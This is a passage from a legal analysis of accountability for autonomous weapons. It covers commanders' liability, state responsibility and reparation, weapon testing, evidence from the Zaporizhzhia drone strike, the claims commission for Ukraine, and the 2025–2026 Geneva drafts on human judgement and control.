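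Buchan and Tsagourias list measures commanders could take, such as making sure engineers have tested the weapon, limiting where and for how long it operates, and having it programmed to recognise protected targets. They do not expect commanders to check every line of code. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) proposes using commanders' duties, including a duty to investigate when an autonomous weapon does something unexpected, to define how much human control the weapon needs. A post on Justice in Conflict points out that commanders often lack technical expertise, but Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept this as an excuse, since officers can ask for training or advice before they use a weapon they do not understand.

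### A weapon that makes the same mistake twice

In the earlier example, a well-tested weapon mistook a lorry carrying solar panels for a radar and killed the driver. Suppose engineers trace the error to glare and tell the colonel whose crews launch the weapon, but she changes nothing. A crew that has read the engineers' report then launches the weapon in daylight near a site where builders are installing solar panels, and it kills a second driver.

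| Event | What the colonel knows | Her position as a superior |
|---|---|---|
| The first driver dies | Two years of tests produced no false alarms | No crime to prevent or punish |
| The engineers report | Glare can cause the error again | On notice about future flights |
| The crew launches and the second driver dies | The crew is taking a known risk | Liable if the crew's recklessness is a crime |
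| She takes no action against the crew | The crew has probably committed a crime | Also liable for failing to punish or report it |

Spadaro reaches the same conclusion about the first error. The operator lacked the required state of mind, so the superior cannot be liable for the operator's crime. After that, both know the weapon may repeat the error, and the superior may have to take it out of service until engineers have corrected the fault.

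The colonel might be on notice even if the engineers had not found the cause. Case Matrix Network's digest of rulings includes a judgment holding that information is enough to put a superior on notice if it alerts them to a risk of crimes and the need for further inquiries. A one-line message that the weapon has destroyed a civilian lorry should lead her to ask why. If the army's computers record that she opened the message, that record may help convict her. This is what Filler means by saying that an audit trail can sharpen accountability.

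Glare is a problem only in sunlight, so she could ground the weapon during the day and still allow flights at night. Under the Bemba judgment, this restriction might well be enough, because it would disrupt operations less than a complete ban and she could reasonably expect it to prevent the error. It would also give the prosecutor a concrete measure that she could have taken but did not.

The colonel's liability for the second death depends on which law the court applies. Under Additional Protocol I, recklessness may be enough to convict the crew, and the colonel may then be liable as their superior. The ICC would probably acquit the crew of attacking civilians. It could not then convict her of failing to prevent a crime by the crew, even though she knew as much as they did.

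If the colonel hides the report, the crew launches in good faith and commits no crime, so command responsibility does not apply under either treaty. Keeping the crew ignorant therefore protects her from that charge. A prosecutor would have to charge her directly, for example with committing a crime through an innocent crew, and prove her own recklessness or, at the ICC, her intent and knowledge.

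The colonel may also know more than any of her crews because she sees the whole operation. If twenty crews fly once each, and each has an independent 20% chance of killing a driver, the chance that at least one will do so is about 99%. Like the operator who launches 50 unreliable weapons, she can be virtually certain of a death, although no single crew is. At the ICC, this knowledge cannot make her liable under command responsibility unless a crew is guilty, so the prosecutor would again need to charge her directly.

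### Updates and new commanders

A software update can change what the colonel knows. If engineers tell her that a new version ignores glare and show her convincing tests, she may reasonably resume daylight flights. If a third driver then dies because the fix works on only one type of panel, her legal position may be close to what it was after the first death. It would be much worse if she had accepted the engineers' word without asking whether they had tested the fix on solar panels.

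Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander who fails to install an available upgrade should have known that the old version was more likely to hit civilians. This argument is too simple if the upgrade is untested, because it may fix one error and introduce another. A commander who keeps the weapon on the ground for a week while engineers test the new version is being careful. Buchan and Tsagourias also warn against unlimited automatic updates. An automatic update could leave a commander relying on test results for a version the weapon no longer runs.

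Officers also change posts more often than armies replace their weapons. According to Case Matrix Network, the Yugoslavia tribunal held, and repeated in the Perišić case, that commanders are not liable for failing to punish crimes that subordinates committed before the commander took over. A new colonel would therefore not be liable for failing to punish the crew that killed the second driver. Buchan and Tsagourias think this rule is too lenient and that a successor should have a duty to deal with past crimes. But the rule does not protect the new colonel if she finds the engineers' report in the files and lets the flights continue, because any later crime would happen under her own command.

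### Swarms with several commanders

A swarm is a group of weapons that coordinate to pursue a common goal. Spadaro cites research showing that operators cannot control a swarm as a whole and can only change how its members respond to each other and to their surroundings. If one drone sends the others a false match, its error may also spread. The drones that flew towards Zaporizhzhia in a group emitted no radio signals, so they probably could not share targets.

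Several people can have effective control over the same subordinates, and each is responsible according to the control they had. Suppose two brigades contribute drones to a swarm and a joint headquarters can ground all of them. The first brigade's commander learns that the software confuses ambulances with troop carriers. He can withdraw his own drones and warn the others, but he cannot order the second brigade to stop. Under the Čelebići appeal judgment, influence alone does not make him the second brigade's superior, however much its members respect his advice.

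If he sends the warning and the second brigade's commander ignores it, she is on notice about her own crews. If he withdraws his drones and tells nobody, he may have done all the doctrine requires of him, because it concerns crimes by his own subordinates. He might still break his army's rules on reporting faults.

Buchan and Tsagourias think that programmers could also count as commanders, but only in very exceptional cases where they share control of the operation. They exclude manufacturers and the officials who approve a weapon for military use.

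The hardest case is one in which the brigade commander knows about the fault but cannot stop the swarm, and nobody at the headquarters that can stop it knows about the fault. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, the general at headquarters would probably escape liability if no information about the fault had arrived there. The ICC's "should have known" test is stricter, and a prosecutor could argue that a general in charge of a shared swarm should have made sure that fault reports from every brigade reached someone who could ground it. Even then, the general would be liable only if one of the people launching the drones had committed a crime.

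## State responsibility, investigation and reparation

State responsibility is a state's legal liability for breaches of international law attributable to it, and it involves no criminal trial. A state may be responsible for an unlawful attack even if nobody who launched or commanded the weapon committed a crime. A state that has broken international law must stop the breach and repair the harm.

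### Why an army's conduct binds the state

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 59 articles completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of all of a state's organs, including its army, to the state. Under Article 7, this covers soldiers who exceed their authority or disobey orders.

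Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a special rule for war, requires a party to the conflict that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions to pay compensation "if the case demands". It also makes the party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", which many lawyers think includes looting by an off-duty soldier.

None of these articles requires proof of what a soldier knew or intended. In 2005 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, held Uganda responsible for killings and looting by its troops in Congo. It did not have to convict any soldier or find out what orders the troops had received. In 2022 it set the compensation at $325 million.

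A prosecutor who wants to try someone for the Zaporizhzhia strike has to find out who launched the drone. A claimant against Russia only has to show that Russian forces did, whether the crew belonged to the 50th Varyag brigade or to Rubicon. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon's actions are those of the state that fields it, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a gun or to a soldier. She accepts that attribution is more complicated when an armed group uses the weapon. A state is responsible for its army's decision to use a private developer's software, but not automatically for the developer's carelessness.

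Once a breach is established, the responsible state owes full reparation. This can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. When someone has been killed, only compensation and satisfaction are possible.

### When a malfunction breaks no rule

State responsibility may not close the accountability gap. An army's use of a weapon is attributable to its state, but the state is responsible only if that use also breaches an international obligation. The International Law Commission's articles contain no general requirement of fault, so whether fault is needed depends on the rule the state is said to have broken. Many IHL rules require reasonable conduct, and a state that acted reasonably may not have breached them even if its weapon harmed civilians.

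Suppose a well-tested autonomous weapon mistakes a lorry carrying solar panels for a radar and kills the civilian driver. If the army did what was feasible to verify its targets, and a reasonable commander would not have expected civilian deaths, the state probably broke neither the rules on precautions nor the rule on proportionality. Lawyers disagree about whether it broke the rule on distinction. On a strict reading, it did, because it attacked a civilian, even if the mistake was reasonable. On the more common reading, a state breaks the rule only if its forces knew or should have known that the target was civilian. If that is right, the state owes the driver's family no reparation under IHL.

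Even on the strict reading, the state might plead force majeure under Article 23 of the Commission's articles. This defence covers an unforeseen event beyond a state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. But it fails if the state assumed the risk of that event, as a state arguably does when its army activates a weapon knowing it will sometimes misidentify targets.

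Armies may also call something a malfunction when better preparation would have prevented it. In June 1998, during Eritrea's war with Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb Mekele airport in Ethiopia dropped cluster bombs near a school, killing more than 50 civilians. The claims commission the two countries set up after the war accepted that Eritrea had meant to hit the airport. It recognised that someone might have loaded the same wrong targeting data into both aircraft's computers, and that Eritrea had few experienced pilots or ground crew. In 2004 it still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. Two of three bombing runs had gone far off target, and Eritrea had not taken proper steps afterwards to prevent a repeat.

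The commission did not need to establish who had loaded the data or whether that person was guilty of anything. The case supports Bo's reply to Heller that a mistaken attack can result from faults in the whole process of choosing targets. It also suggests that a claim over autonomous weapons might succeed by showing a pattern of mistakes. One drone hitting an apartment building could be bad luck, but if a third of the drones in a campaign do so, the army has probably been careless, even if nobody can identify the line of code or technician responsible.

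### Crootof's war torts

Crootof proposes compensating more victims by borrowing from tort law, the part of national law that lets people claim compensation for wrongs, whether or not those wrongs are crimes. She defines "war torts" as serious violations of IHL that give rise to state responsibility. For autonomous weapons, she wants that responsibility to be strict, meaning that victims would have to show that the weapon caused their injury, but not that anyone had been careless. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

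One of her reasons for strict liability is that carelessness would be nearly impossible to prove when so many people design, build and use a weapon. Another is that strict liability would give armies a reason to fly the weapon less often and over less populated areas. Suppose an army takes all reasonable care and its weapon still kills one civilian in every 200 flights. If the army were liable only for negligence, it would pay nothing however many flights it launched, but under strict liability it would pay for every death.

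The strength of that reason depends on how much is paid for each death. At $100,000 per death, the expected cost is $500 a flight, which is trivial compared with the cost of a million-dollar missile. Actual payments have been modest. Crootof cites a report that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. Strict liability at that level would help some families but would hardly change how an army fights.

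Crootof thinks states object more to moral blame than to paying compensation. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States offered the families compensation within days. It contested the ICJ's jurisdiction when Iran sued, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million without admitting fault. Strict liability between states also has a precedent in a 1972 treaty, which makes a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite fell there in 1978. The precedent is an imperfect match for autonomous weapons, because satellites aren't designed to strike targets and the two countries weren't at war.

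The 2016 proposal defines a war tort as a serious violation of IHL, so it is hard to see how the lorry driver's death could be one if it violated nothing. Crootof seems to assume that a weapon can violate IHL even when nobody using it does. She deals with the problem more directly in her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, where she objects that "no entity is liable for lawful but unintended harmful acts" in war, whatever weapon caused them.

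Extending strict liability to every weapon also avoids a perverse incentive. Suppose a commander can lawfully attack a headquarters with either an autonomous drone likely to kill one civilian or a bomb likely to kill three. If strict liability applied only to autonomous weapons, the army would have to pay for the one death but not for the three, so the bomb would be the cheaper choice. But covering every weapon makes the scheme far more expensive, and governments would be less likely to agree to it.

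A scheme limited to autonomous weapons would also create a new problem of proof. Instead of showing that someone was careless, victims would have to show that the weapon had selected its own target. If a drone can also be flown manually, the army could say a pilot was flying it, and only the army would have the records.

Politics may be the biggest obstacle. Crootof acknowledges that states have shown little interest in international tort liability. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, and when she wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction in general. She suggests a specialised tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims who cannot afford to bring a case and whose governments prefer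 not to. For this to work, the states that field autonomous weapons would still have to join the tribunal.

### Reviewing and testing a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result, and no outside body checks it. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol have the same duty, although the United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

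A reviewer would probably not have rejected the AI version of the Molniya outright, because a propane tank at a military base can be a lawful target. A good review would have restricted its use, for instance by forbidding flights to targets close to homes. No published account mentions a Russian review. Russia is a party to the Protocol, so failing to carry one out would be a breach in itself. But to get compensation for that breach, victims would have to show that a review would have prevented the harm.

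Reviews are easier for weapons that stay the same, such as shells, than for autonomous weapons, because an update can suddenly change what an autonomous weapon attacks. Repeating the full review after every minor correction would be impractical, but it would be sensible to repeat it whenever an update changes the target profile or could noticeably change the error rate.

The quality of testing also limits how reliable a review can be. Human Rights Watch explains in its June 2026 briefing that formal methods of verifying software are hard to apply to AI, so developers depend on simulations and trials that reveal only part of a system's behaviour. The briefing is about decision-support systems, but autonomous weapons have the same problem.

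Trials are poor at revealing rare errors. If a weapon attacks a civilian vehicle in one flight out of 100 on average, the chance that it completes 300 test flights without doing so is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 flights without such an attack are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but the army would need about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. Test conditions must also resemble those in which the army will use the weapon, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

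An army could collect the missing data by using the weapon in combat, as Ukraine says Russia did over Zaporizhzhia. Human Rights Watch rejects this. It argues that developers may improve a system step by step, but may not use it on real people as a substitute for finding out beforehand how it behaves. It also argues that withdrawing a faulty system later is not a sufficient safeguard. Its argument seems right for a weapon whose error rate is unknown. Armies will still learn from every weapon's first use in combat, but the legal question is whether they knew enough before that use to foresee the danger to civilians.

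### Investigating a strike

States must investigate suspected war crimes. The Geneva Conventions require them to search for people accused of grave breaches and either try them or hand them over to another state that will. The ICRC regards a state's duty to investigate war crimes by its own forces as customary law.

The duties to investigate begin with the suspicion of a crime. This works badly for autonomous weapons because a death caused by unforeseeable glare may look identical at the scene to one caused by a commander who ignored a warning. If the army opens an inquiry only when it suspects a crime, it may already have overwritten the data needed to distinguish them. Air accident investigators don't wait for evidence of wrongdoing, and armies could likewise preserve the records whenever an autonomous weapon unexpectedly kills a civilian.

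The records an investigator would want are in several hands:

| Evidence | What it could show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and flight plan | Where people sent the weapon, and why they thought the target lawful | The unit and its headquarters |
| Software version and target profile | What the weapon was able to attack that day | The developer and the army, and sometimes whoever finds the wreckage |
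| Training pictures and test results | Known errors, and who had read about them | The developer and the officials who bought the weapon |
| Flight log, sensor data and saved video | What the weapon detected, and how close the match was | The weapon itself, unless it transmitted them |
| Earlier strikes and fault reports | Whether the failure was foreseeable | The army |
| Fragments, damage and witnesses | What the weapon hit, and who was there | The authorities where it landed |

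The exact software version matters because a later one may no longer make the error. An investigator who tests the wrong version might conclude that the operator was at fault. Draft provisions on traceability under discussion in Geneva could help. But Human Rights Watch points out that military secrecy, trade secrets and poor documentation, as well as complexity, can prevent people from explaining a system's output.

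The side that carried out the attack holds most of this evidence. The ICJ faced a similar problem in its first case, which concerned mines, a simple kind of autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines. It held that a state without access to the other side's territory may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, and concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. A state that refuses to hand over its logs might therefore lose anyway. A criminal court is less free to draw such inferences, because the accused soldier may have no control over what the army keeps secret.

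Article 90 of the Protocol set up a standing fact-finding commission that could investigate a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia. It can act only if both sides accept its role, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019.

### What the computer from Zaporizhzhia can prove

The Ukrainian experts who, according to Meduza, read the code on the unencrypted computer may also be able to run it. Investigators could then repeat the software's target selection, which they cannot do with a soldier's decision. They could show the software pictures of the petrol station taken along the drone's approach and see whether it picks out a propane tank, from what distance, and what it does when a wall is in the way. They could also try thousands of pictures of other places to estimate how often it finds tanks where there are none.

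The stored terrain images may matter more in court because, if they cover a route that ends at this station, they are strong evidence that people sent the drone there. That is the main fact in any claim that Russia attacked a civilian object.

Re-running the software would show how it responds to the investigators' pictures, which may differ from what the camera captured on 6 July because of the light, the angle or vibration. The code would not show who launched the drone, what that person believed about the station, or whether a commander had read reports of earlier crashes. The readable computer also may not have come from the fatal drone.

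The lack of encryption also has a drawback, because anyone who can read such a computer may be able to alter its data. Investigators can copy the memory as soon as they recover the computer and calculate a hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the data. A hash calculated in a laboratory a week later would not reveal changes made during that week. Ukraine would need photographs and signed records documenting the computer's handling from the wreckage to the laboratory.

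Markings on hardware can help trace its supplier. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence used such markings to date an Nvidia computer in a Russian cruise missile to March 2025, after sweeping Western export restrictions on Russia had begun.

Ukraine may hold the most important missing evidence. The wreckage cannot show whether the station was supplying the army, but sales records and army supply contracts could. If they showed military customers, Ukraine would have a reason to keep them secret.

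### Suing Russia or a company

The families of the three people killed could sue Russia in Ukraine. States are normally immune from suits in other countries' courts, but Ukraine's Supreme Court decided in April 2022 that Russia has no immunity against claims for war damage. Collecting any damages would be much harder, because Ukrainian courts can seize only property in Ukraine, and courts elsewhere generally respect Russia's immunity. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had broken international law by letting victims of Nazi forces sue Germany in Italian courts, even though the crimes were grave and Germany admitted them. State property used for public purposes, such as central bank reserves, has separate protection from seizure.

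International courts can do little for the families. Russia does not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and no treaty gives that court power over ordinary breaches of IHL. The European Court of Human Rights can judge Russia's conduct only up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The International Criminal Court can order reparations only from someone it has convicted.

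Companies do not usually have a state's immunity. A post on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC suggests suing manufacturers and programmers in tort, which does not require the state of mind that a war crime does. But a weapon is not defective merely because it kills people. The families could argue that the Molniya's navigation was defective because the drone flew into a building, but this would be a strange claim, since a drone without the defect would have gone on to blow up a propane tank beside the customers. The drone's makers are also presumably in Russia, where a Ukrainian judgment would be hard to enforce.

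Nvidia is easier to bring to court, but a claim against it would be weaker. The families would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it was careless about where its computers went, and that this carelessness led to the deaths. Nvidia could answer that it sells a general-purpose product to robot builders, not to Russia, and that the Russian army would otherwise have used another computer or a human pilot. The claim would be stronger if Nvidia had kept supplying a distributor that it knew was passing computers on to Russia. American courts may have to decide similar questions, because in December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas, alleging that the companies had failed to keep their chips out of weapons used against Ukraine.

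### The claims commission for Ukraine

The most promising route for the families is outside the courts, through the Register of Damage in The Hague. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that expelled Russia in 2022, set up the register in 2023 to record losses from the invasion. People file claims through Diia, the Ukrainian government's app and website. By the end of September 2026 the register had received 195,000 claims and recorded some 65,000 of them, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026). By mid-November it had received about 200,000, according to Anderson's *In the digital realm of the “RD4U”* (2026).

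The death of a relative is one of the 43 categories of claim, so the families can file now. But the register only checks and records claims. A separate International Claims Commission, which does not exist yet, is to decide how much each claimant should get. It cannot start work until its founding treaty, dated 16 December 2025, has 25 ratifications and enough money. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reports that by 1 October, 40 countries and the European Union had signed the treaty, but only nine countries and the EU had ratified it. About ten more had told Ukraine they would ratify it soon, which would still leave the treaty about five short.

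If the commission starts work, the families should have a fairly simple case. The *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, as published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (2026), covers damage from Russia's wrongful acts since 24 February 2022, including the aggression itself and breaches of IHL. The commission must treat Russia as responsible for all the damage those acts caused. The families would therefore probably not have to prove that the station was civilian, that the expected harm was excessive or that software selected the tank. They would have to show that a drone from Russia's invasion killed their relative, and a genuine malfunction would not defeat their claim.

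A UN commission set a precedent for this after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, awarding about $52 billion for losses that resulted directly from the invasion. Iraq paid out of its oil revenues because the UN Security Council required it to. The Council cannot require the same of Russia, because Russia can veto its resolutions.

Getting the money is therefore the main difficulty. Völkerrechtsblog's *Designed for Justice, Dependent on Politics* (2026) points out that the treaty has no means of enforcing awards if Russia refuses to cooperate, that the member states do not have to pay them, and that the compensation fund is still under discussion. Russia could join the commission if it accepted responsibility, committed to honouring the decisions and reimbursed the other members' costs, but this is unlikely while the war continues. According to ZMINA, Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe,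 Mykola Tochytskyi, said trust in the system would not grow until people saw a first real payment.

Even families who were paid in full might not learn why the drone hit the wall or who sent it, since the commission would have little need to find out. The commission also helps only people harmed by Russia's wrongful acts. If one of the autonomous weapons that Ukraine is testing in Crimea killed a civilian there by mistake, the victim's family could not base a claim on the war itself being unlawful, because Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion. They would have to prove that Ukraine had broken IHL, and they would probably fail if its forces had taken every reasonable precaution.

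## Human judgement and control in the proposed rules

Whether a state took every reasonable precaution with an autonomous weapon depends partly on how much control a person should have kept over it. No treaty directly specifies how much. States have discussed the question in Geneva since 2014, first at annual expert meetings and later in the Group of Governmental Experts, which they decided to set up in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In September 2026, the group agreed on draft elements for a possible instrument after long arguments about how to describe the human role.

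### Three standards for the human role

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. No treaty defines it. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes suggested that it requires predictable, reliable technology, a user with accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and a system for holding people accountable. The phrase is still in use. The ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), released during the November review conference, that states must act now to preserve such control.

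Stop Killer Robots argued in March 2026 that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is too strong, because someone who launches a weapon they know they cannot control may be to blame for that reason. The claim is more plausible for people who had formal control but no real chance to use it, such as a junior operator told to supervise 50 drones on one screen.

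The United States has had its own standard since 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who order and carry out attacks can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The directive was last updated in 2023, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute. The Pentagon deliberately set no fixed threshold for "appropriate." A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a drone looking for targets in a city.

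According to the Lieber Institute, the standard means in practice that operators must be able to override the weapon when necessary. That goes further than the directive, whose definition of autonomous weapons covers both those that operators can override and those they cannot. The directive does require realistic testing, and it requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else to stop or get further input from an operator.

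American diplomats prefer "judgment" to "control" because a person can have one without the other. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva group, the United States argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike may control the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. The 20-second approvals reported in Gaza illustrate this. Planners can also exercise judgement without control if they think hard about a strike and then launch a drone that nobody can stop.

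The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva group's draft of 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, the UN's term. "Context-appropriate" is about as vague as "appropriate", but the draft also listed measures that states should take to achieve it.

| | Meaningful human control (Roff and Moyes) | Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | Context-appropriate human judgement and control (December 2025 draft) |
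|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accurate information about the weapon, the intended result and the surroundings | Training, and enough testing to show that the weapon works as expected | Enough to anticipate the weapon's effects and assess the legal obligations |
| Time | Human judgement at a point when it can still affect the attack | No fixed minimum, but the weapon must keep to the intended time and area | No minimum for deciding, but limits on how long the weapon operates |
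| Power to intervene | A chance to step in before it is too late | Depends on the weapon and the mission | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon |

### Applying the standards to Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia drone would probably fail Roff and Moyes' test. Its operators knew which station it was flying to and roughly what it would attack. But according to Ukraine, Russia was still testing these drones, so the operators may have had little evidence that this one was reliable, and they could not intervene because it had no radio. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, so the comparison with shells is a fair answer on intervention. But it is a poor answer on reliability, because armies know a great deal about how shells behave.

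The American standard does not bind Russia, but under it the planners arguably exercised judgement over the use of force, because they chose the petrol station and sent a drone that looked for a particular type of object. The missing radio would not settle whether they had. The stronger objection would be that an army still trying out a drone over a city can hardly have shown beforehand that the weapon would perform as intended.

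The drone would meet several of the conditions in the December 2025 draft. It flew to one place to make one attack, which satisfies the limits on area, duration and number of strikes. The draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, so even a drone nobody can contact could pass if it had such a mechanism. It is not publicly known whether the Molniya did. The drone would most clearly fail on its target, because the draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects". A propane tank at a petrol station is not one in the ordinary sense, even if the station supplied the army.

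More control would not necessarily have saved anyone. If the station was civilian, a pilot with a perfect video link and full control of the drone could have flown it into the same tank and committed a war crime. These standards are most useful when people want to obey the law but may lose control of what the weapon does.

### How the December draft changed

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a June version, a July draft report and a revision of 3 September between the December draft and the final report. The group adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September. Several provisions changed between versions, judging by the ICRC's comments on the July draft and delegates' statements in September. The UN's transcripts of the September meetings are automatically generated and may contain errors in individual words.

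| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Delegates quote it as "control and human judgement" |
| Type of target | Restricted to military objects | Removed by July |
| Making, buying or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Deleted on 3 September |
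| Weapons that change their own mission | States should prevent significant changes without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Missing, according to France |
| Predictability and traceability | No such requirement | Added by July, then disputed |

Delegations had fought over the new word order. In March the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty called for the word "human" to be linked to both judgement and control. In "control and human judgement", it is grammatically linked only to judgement, so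 a government could argue that an automatic safety mechanism supplies the control. That reading would be strained, since France understood the adopted report to confirm that humans exercise control, and Italy added that they may do so directly or indirectly.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026) records the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explaining why the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was deleted. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the report to cover the transfer of such weapons and the risk of their diversion. The deletion matters most for accountability when one army uses a weapon that another country supplied.

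Other changes seem to have come in the last hours. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood the provision on mission parameters. The following week, France listed that provision as missing. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

### Which weapons the draft covers

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon could still meet this description if a person had set its target parameters. Despite the word "lethal", the draft also covered weapons used only to injure people or damage objects.

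In September, states spent days debating how specifically a human must choose the target for a weapon not to count as autonomous. Israel argued that who determines the target matters more than exactly when, according to the United Nations transcript for 1 September. Norway gave examples of choices specific enough to take a weapon outside the text, such as an enemy vehicle with a certain number plate or a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. It did not consider a list of three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield specific enough. China objected to a proposal to make the moment of engagement part of the test, because it did not want the definition to include weapons that wait for something to set them off, some of which date back to the First World War. The ICRC, by contrast, already counts landmines as autonomous weapons.

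Shortly before the group adopted the text, the chair read out his understanding of it. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack, the text covers the weapon. He added that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose it was designed for.

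The Zaporizhzhia drone is close to this line. If planners loaded a general profile of propane tanks and left the software to find one, the drone chose from a category, and the text covers it. If they instead studied pictures of the station and decided to hit one of the three tanks behind the shop, Russia could argue that those tanks were a specific group, much like Norway's convoy, and that the drone fell outside the text. The wreckage might look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need the planning records. The army that holds those records would have a reason to describe its target as narrowly as possible after the event.

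If the text did not cover the attack, any additional rules for autonomous weapons would not apply. To be lawful, the attack would still have to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which apply to every weapon.

### Effects that nobody can anticipate

The December draft banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The ICRC considers this one of the most important provisions and wanted the September session to preserve it.

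The two verbs set separate requirements. On the busy road in the earlier example, a commander could anticipate quite accurately that about half of the vehicles the weapon flagged would be civilian, but would not have limited the weapon's effects as distinction requires. Using the weapon there would break the rule, while using it against the armoured force might not.

The draft did not specify how precisely a user must anticipate the effects. Nobody can foresee every effect, so a rule that required it would ban every weapon. Under the words "as required by IHL", a court would look to what a reasonable commander could have expected, so a government could fairly say that the ban adds nothing to existing law.

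Such a rule could still change what an inquiry looks for. Investigators could ask what evidence the army had before launch about how the weapon would behave in that place, rather than spend what may be years trying to explain why a program misidentified a lorry as a radar. If the army had no such evidence, the user may have broken the rule even if nobody explains the error. For Zaporizhzhia, the most useful evidence would be results from the earlier test flights.

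### Predictability and traceability

The July draft went further and required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. Predictability helps people know before an attack how a weapon is likely to behave, and traceability helps investigators reconstruct afterwards what it did. A weapon could have one without the other. A simple mine is highly predictable but records nothing, while a drone might log every calculation and still behave in ways its makers did not expect.

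Some delegations objected that IHL contains no agreed meaning for these terms. On 3 September the chair kept the paragraph and added explanations, but replaced the requirement to ensure that people understand the weapon with a requirement that it can be understood. The new wording is weaker because an army could comply by supplying a manual, without ensuring that anyone reads it. When he summarised the adopted report a week later, the chair said that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects, but did not mention traceability. It is unclear from these statements whether the traceability requirement survived.

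Even if it did, much would depend on which records armies have to keep and for how long, and outsiders might not get access to them. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. A state can have good reasons to keep its software secret during a war, but secrecy also lets it decide which of its mistakes become known.

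### Responsibility that machines cannot take over

The December draft stated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions. Under this wording, people could not avoid responsibility by claiming that the drone made the decision. But the draft does not identify which person is responsible, so states could agree that a human always is and still disagree about who. It also does not answer Sparrow's objection that blaming the commander may be unfair.

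The draft would also have required states to ensure individual accountability "in accordance with their obligations under IHL", including through a human chain of command. Because IHL does not make every careless killing a crime, this requirement would not have criminalised negligence. Under other, more practical provisions, states should provide understandable interfaces, written guidance for staff, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. Such training might prevent some mistakes. It would also help prosecutors, because an operator who had been taught the weapon's error rate could not easily claim ignorance of it.

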